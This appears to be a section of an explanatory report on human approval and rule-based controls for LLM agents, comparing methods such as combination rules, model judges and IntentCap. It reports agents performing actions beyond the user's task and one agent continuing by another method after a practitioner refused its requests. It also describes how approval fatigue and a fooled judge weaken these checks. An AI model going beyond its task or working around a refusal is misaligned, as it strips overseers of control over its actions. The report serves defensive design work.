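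A reviewer can approve legitimate work that a combination rule would otherwise block, such as the reply about the renewal price. Some systems also let the reviewer edit an action before approving it, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). An employee could then remove a confidential figure from a message and keep the rest.

Approval requests work less well the more of them there are. Suppose a company runs 18,000 agent sessions a day, as Snowflake does, and its combination rules require approval in 5% of them. At a minute each, the 900 requests would take 15 hours a day to review. People faced with too many requests tend to switch them off or approve them by habit. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and in 80 of them the user had let the agent act without asking. Such users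 would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

The same analysis also found 31 reports of requests that gave too little information to judge. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. To recognise a dangerous combination, the reviewer also needs to know what happened earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) presents an approval screen with information that conventional screens omit: the action's arguments, the relevant policy, their links to earlier actions and the consequence.

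Yan tested what happens when users write the approval rules themselves. Participants could allow a kind of action, forbid it or have the agent ask each time. They chose "ask" so often that only 26 of their 140 rules allowed or forbade an action outright. Users approved 133 of the 148 actions that agents carried out beyond the user's task. Participants with these rules blocked less of this overreach than those using two other approval designs, though only one of the differences was statistically reliable. Rules forbidding the use of private data would have blocked all the private-data overreach in the study without stopping any necessary action.

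Refusing an agent's request doesn't always stop the agent. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the agent carried on by another method. The practitioner could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit they had meant to set.

Requiring a reviewer's approval can help when the policy engine's records are incomplete, because the reviewer may know a fact that the engine lacks. But a rule has to trigger the approval request, so a combination of actions that the rule writers didn't foresee may go through without review.

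### How the additions compare

| Method | Predictability | Coverage of new combinations | What someone must specify in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed combination rules | High | Only those that existing labels and rules cover | Labels and forbidden combinations |
| Google's judge | Low, since verdicts may vary | Can recognise some; no published rate | Written rules and the facts they depend on |
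| DAAD | Low, for the same reason | Can recognise some, usually after the event; no published rate | Kinds of harm, users' roles and permissions |
| SHE | Mixed, because some safeguards are instructions to a model | Probably those that resemble past failures; not tested separately | Practice tasks and a way to grade them |
| *Dynamic Capability Scoping* | High once the rules exist, but a model may derive different rules each time | Would deny those outside normal work; untested | A policy that describes normal work fully |
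| IntentCap | High for the checker, lower for the model's proposals | Denies those outside the task in replayed tests | What each source of information may decide |
| Human approval | Depends on the person and their workload | Only if a rule triggers a request | Which actions need approval |

Many of these methods can work together. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes checking an agent's commands with both quick fixed rules and a model, and asking the user to confirm high-impact actions. *Claw-Eval* supports a similar division, with fixed checks for violations a rule can state exactly and a model for questions it can't.

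Whether a judge can override a fixed rule affects both security and the number of false alarms. In Google Cloud's design, the judge adds to the company's access controls and can't override them. If it wrongly approves a call, the agent still has no more access than those controls allow. Letting the judge overturn a fixed denial would reduce false alarms, but an attacker who fooled the judge could then get past the rule as well.
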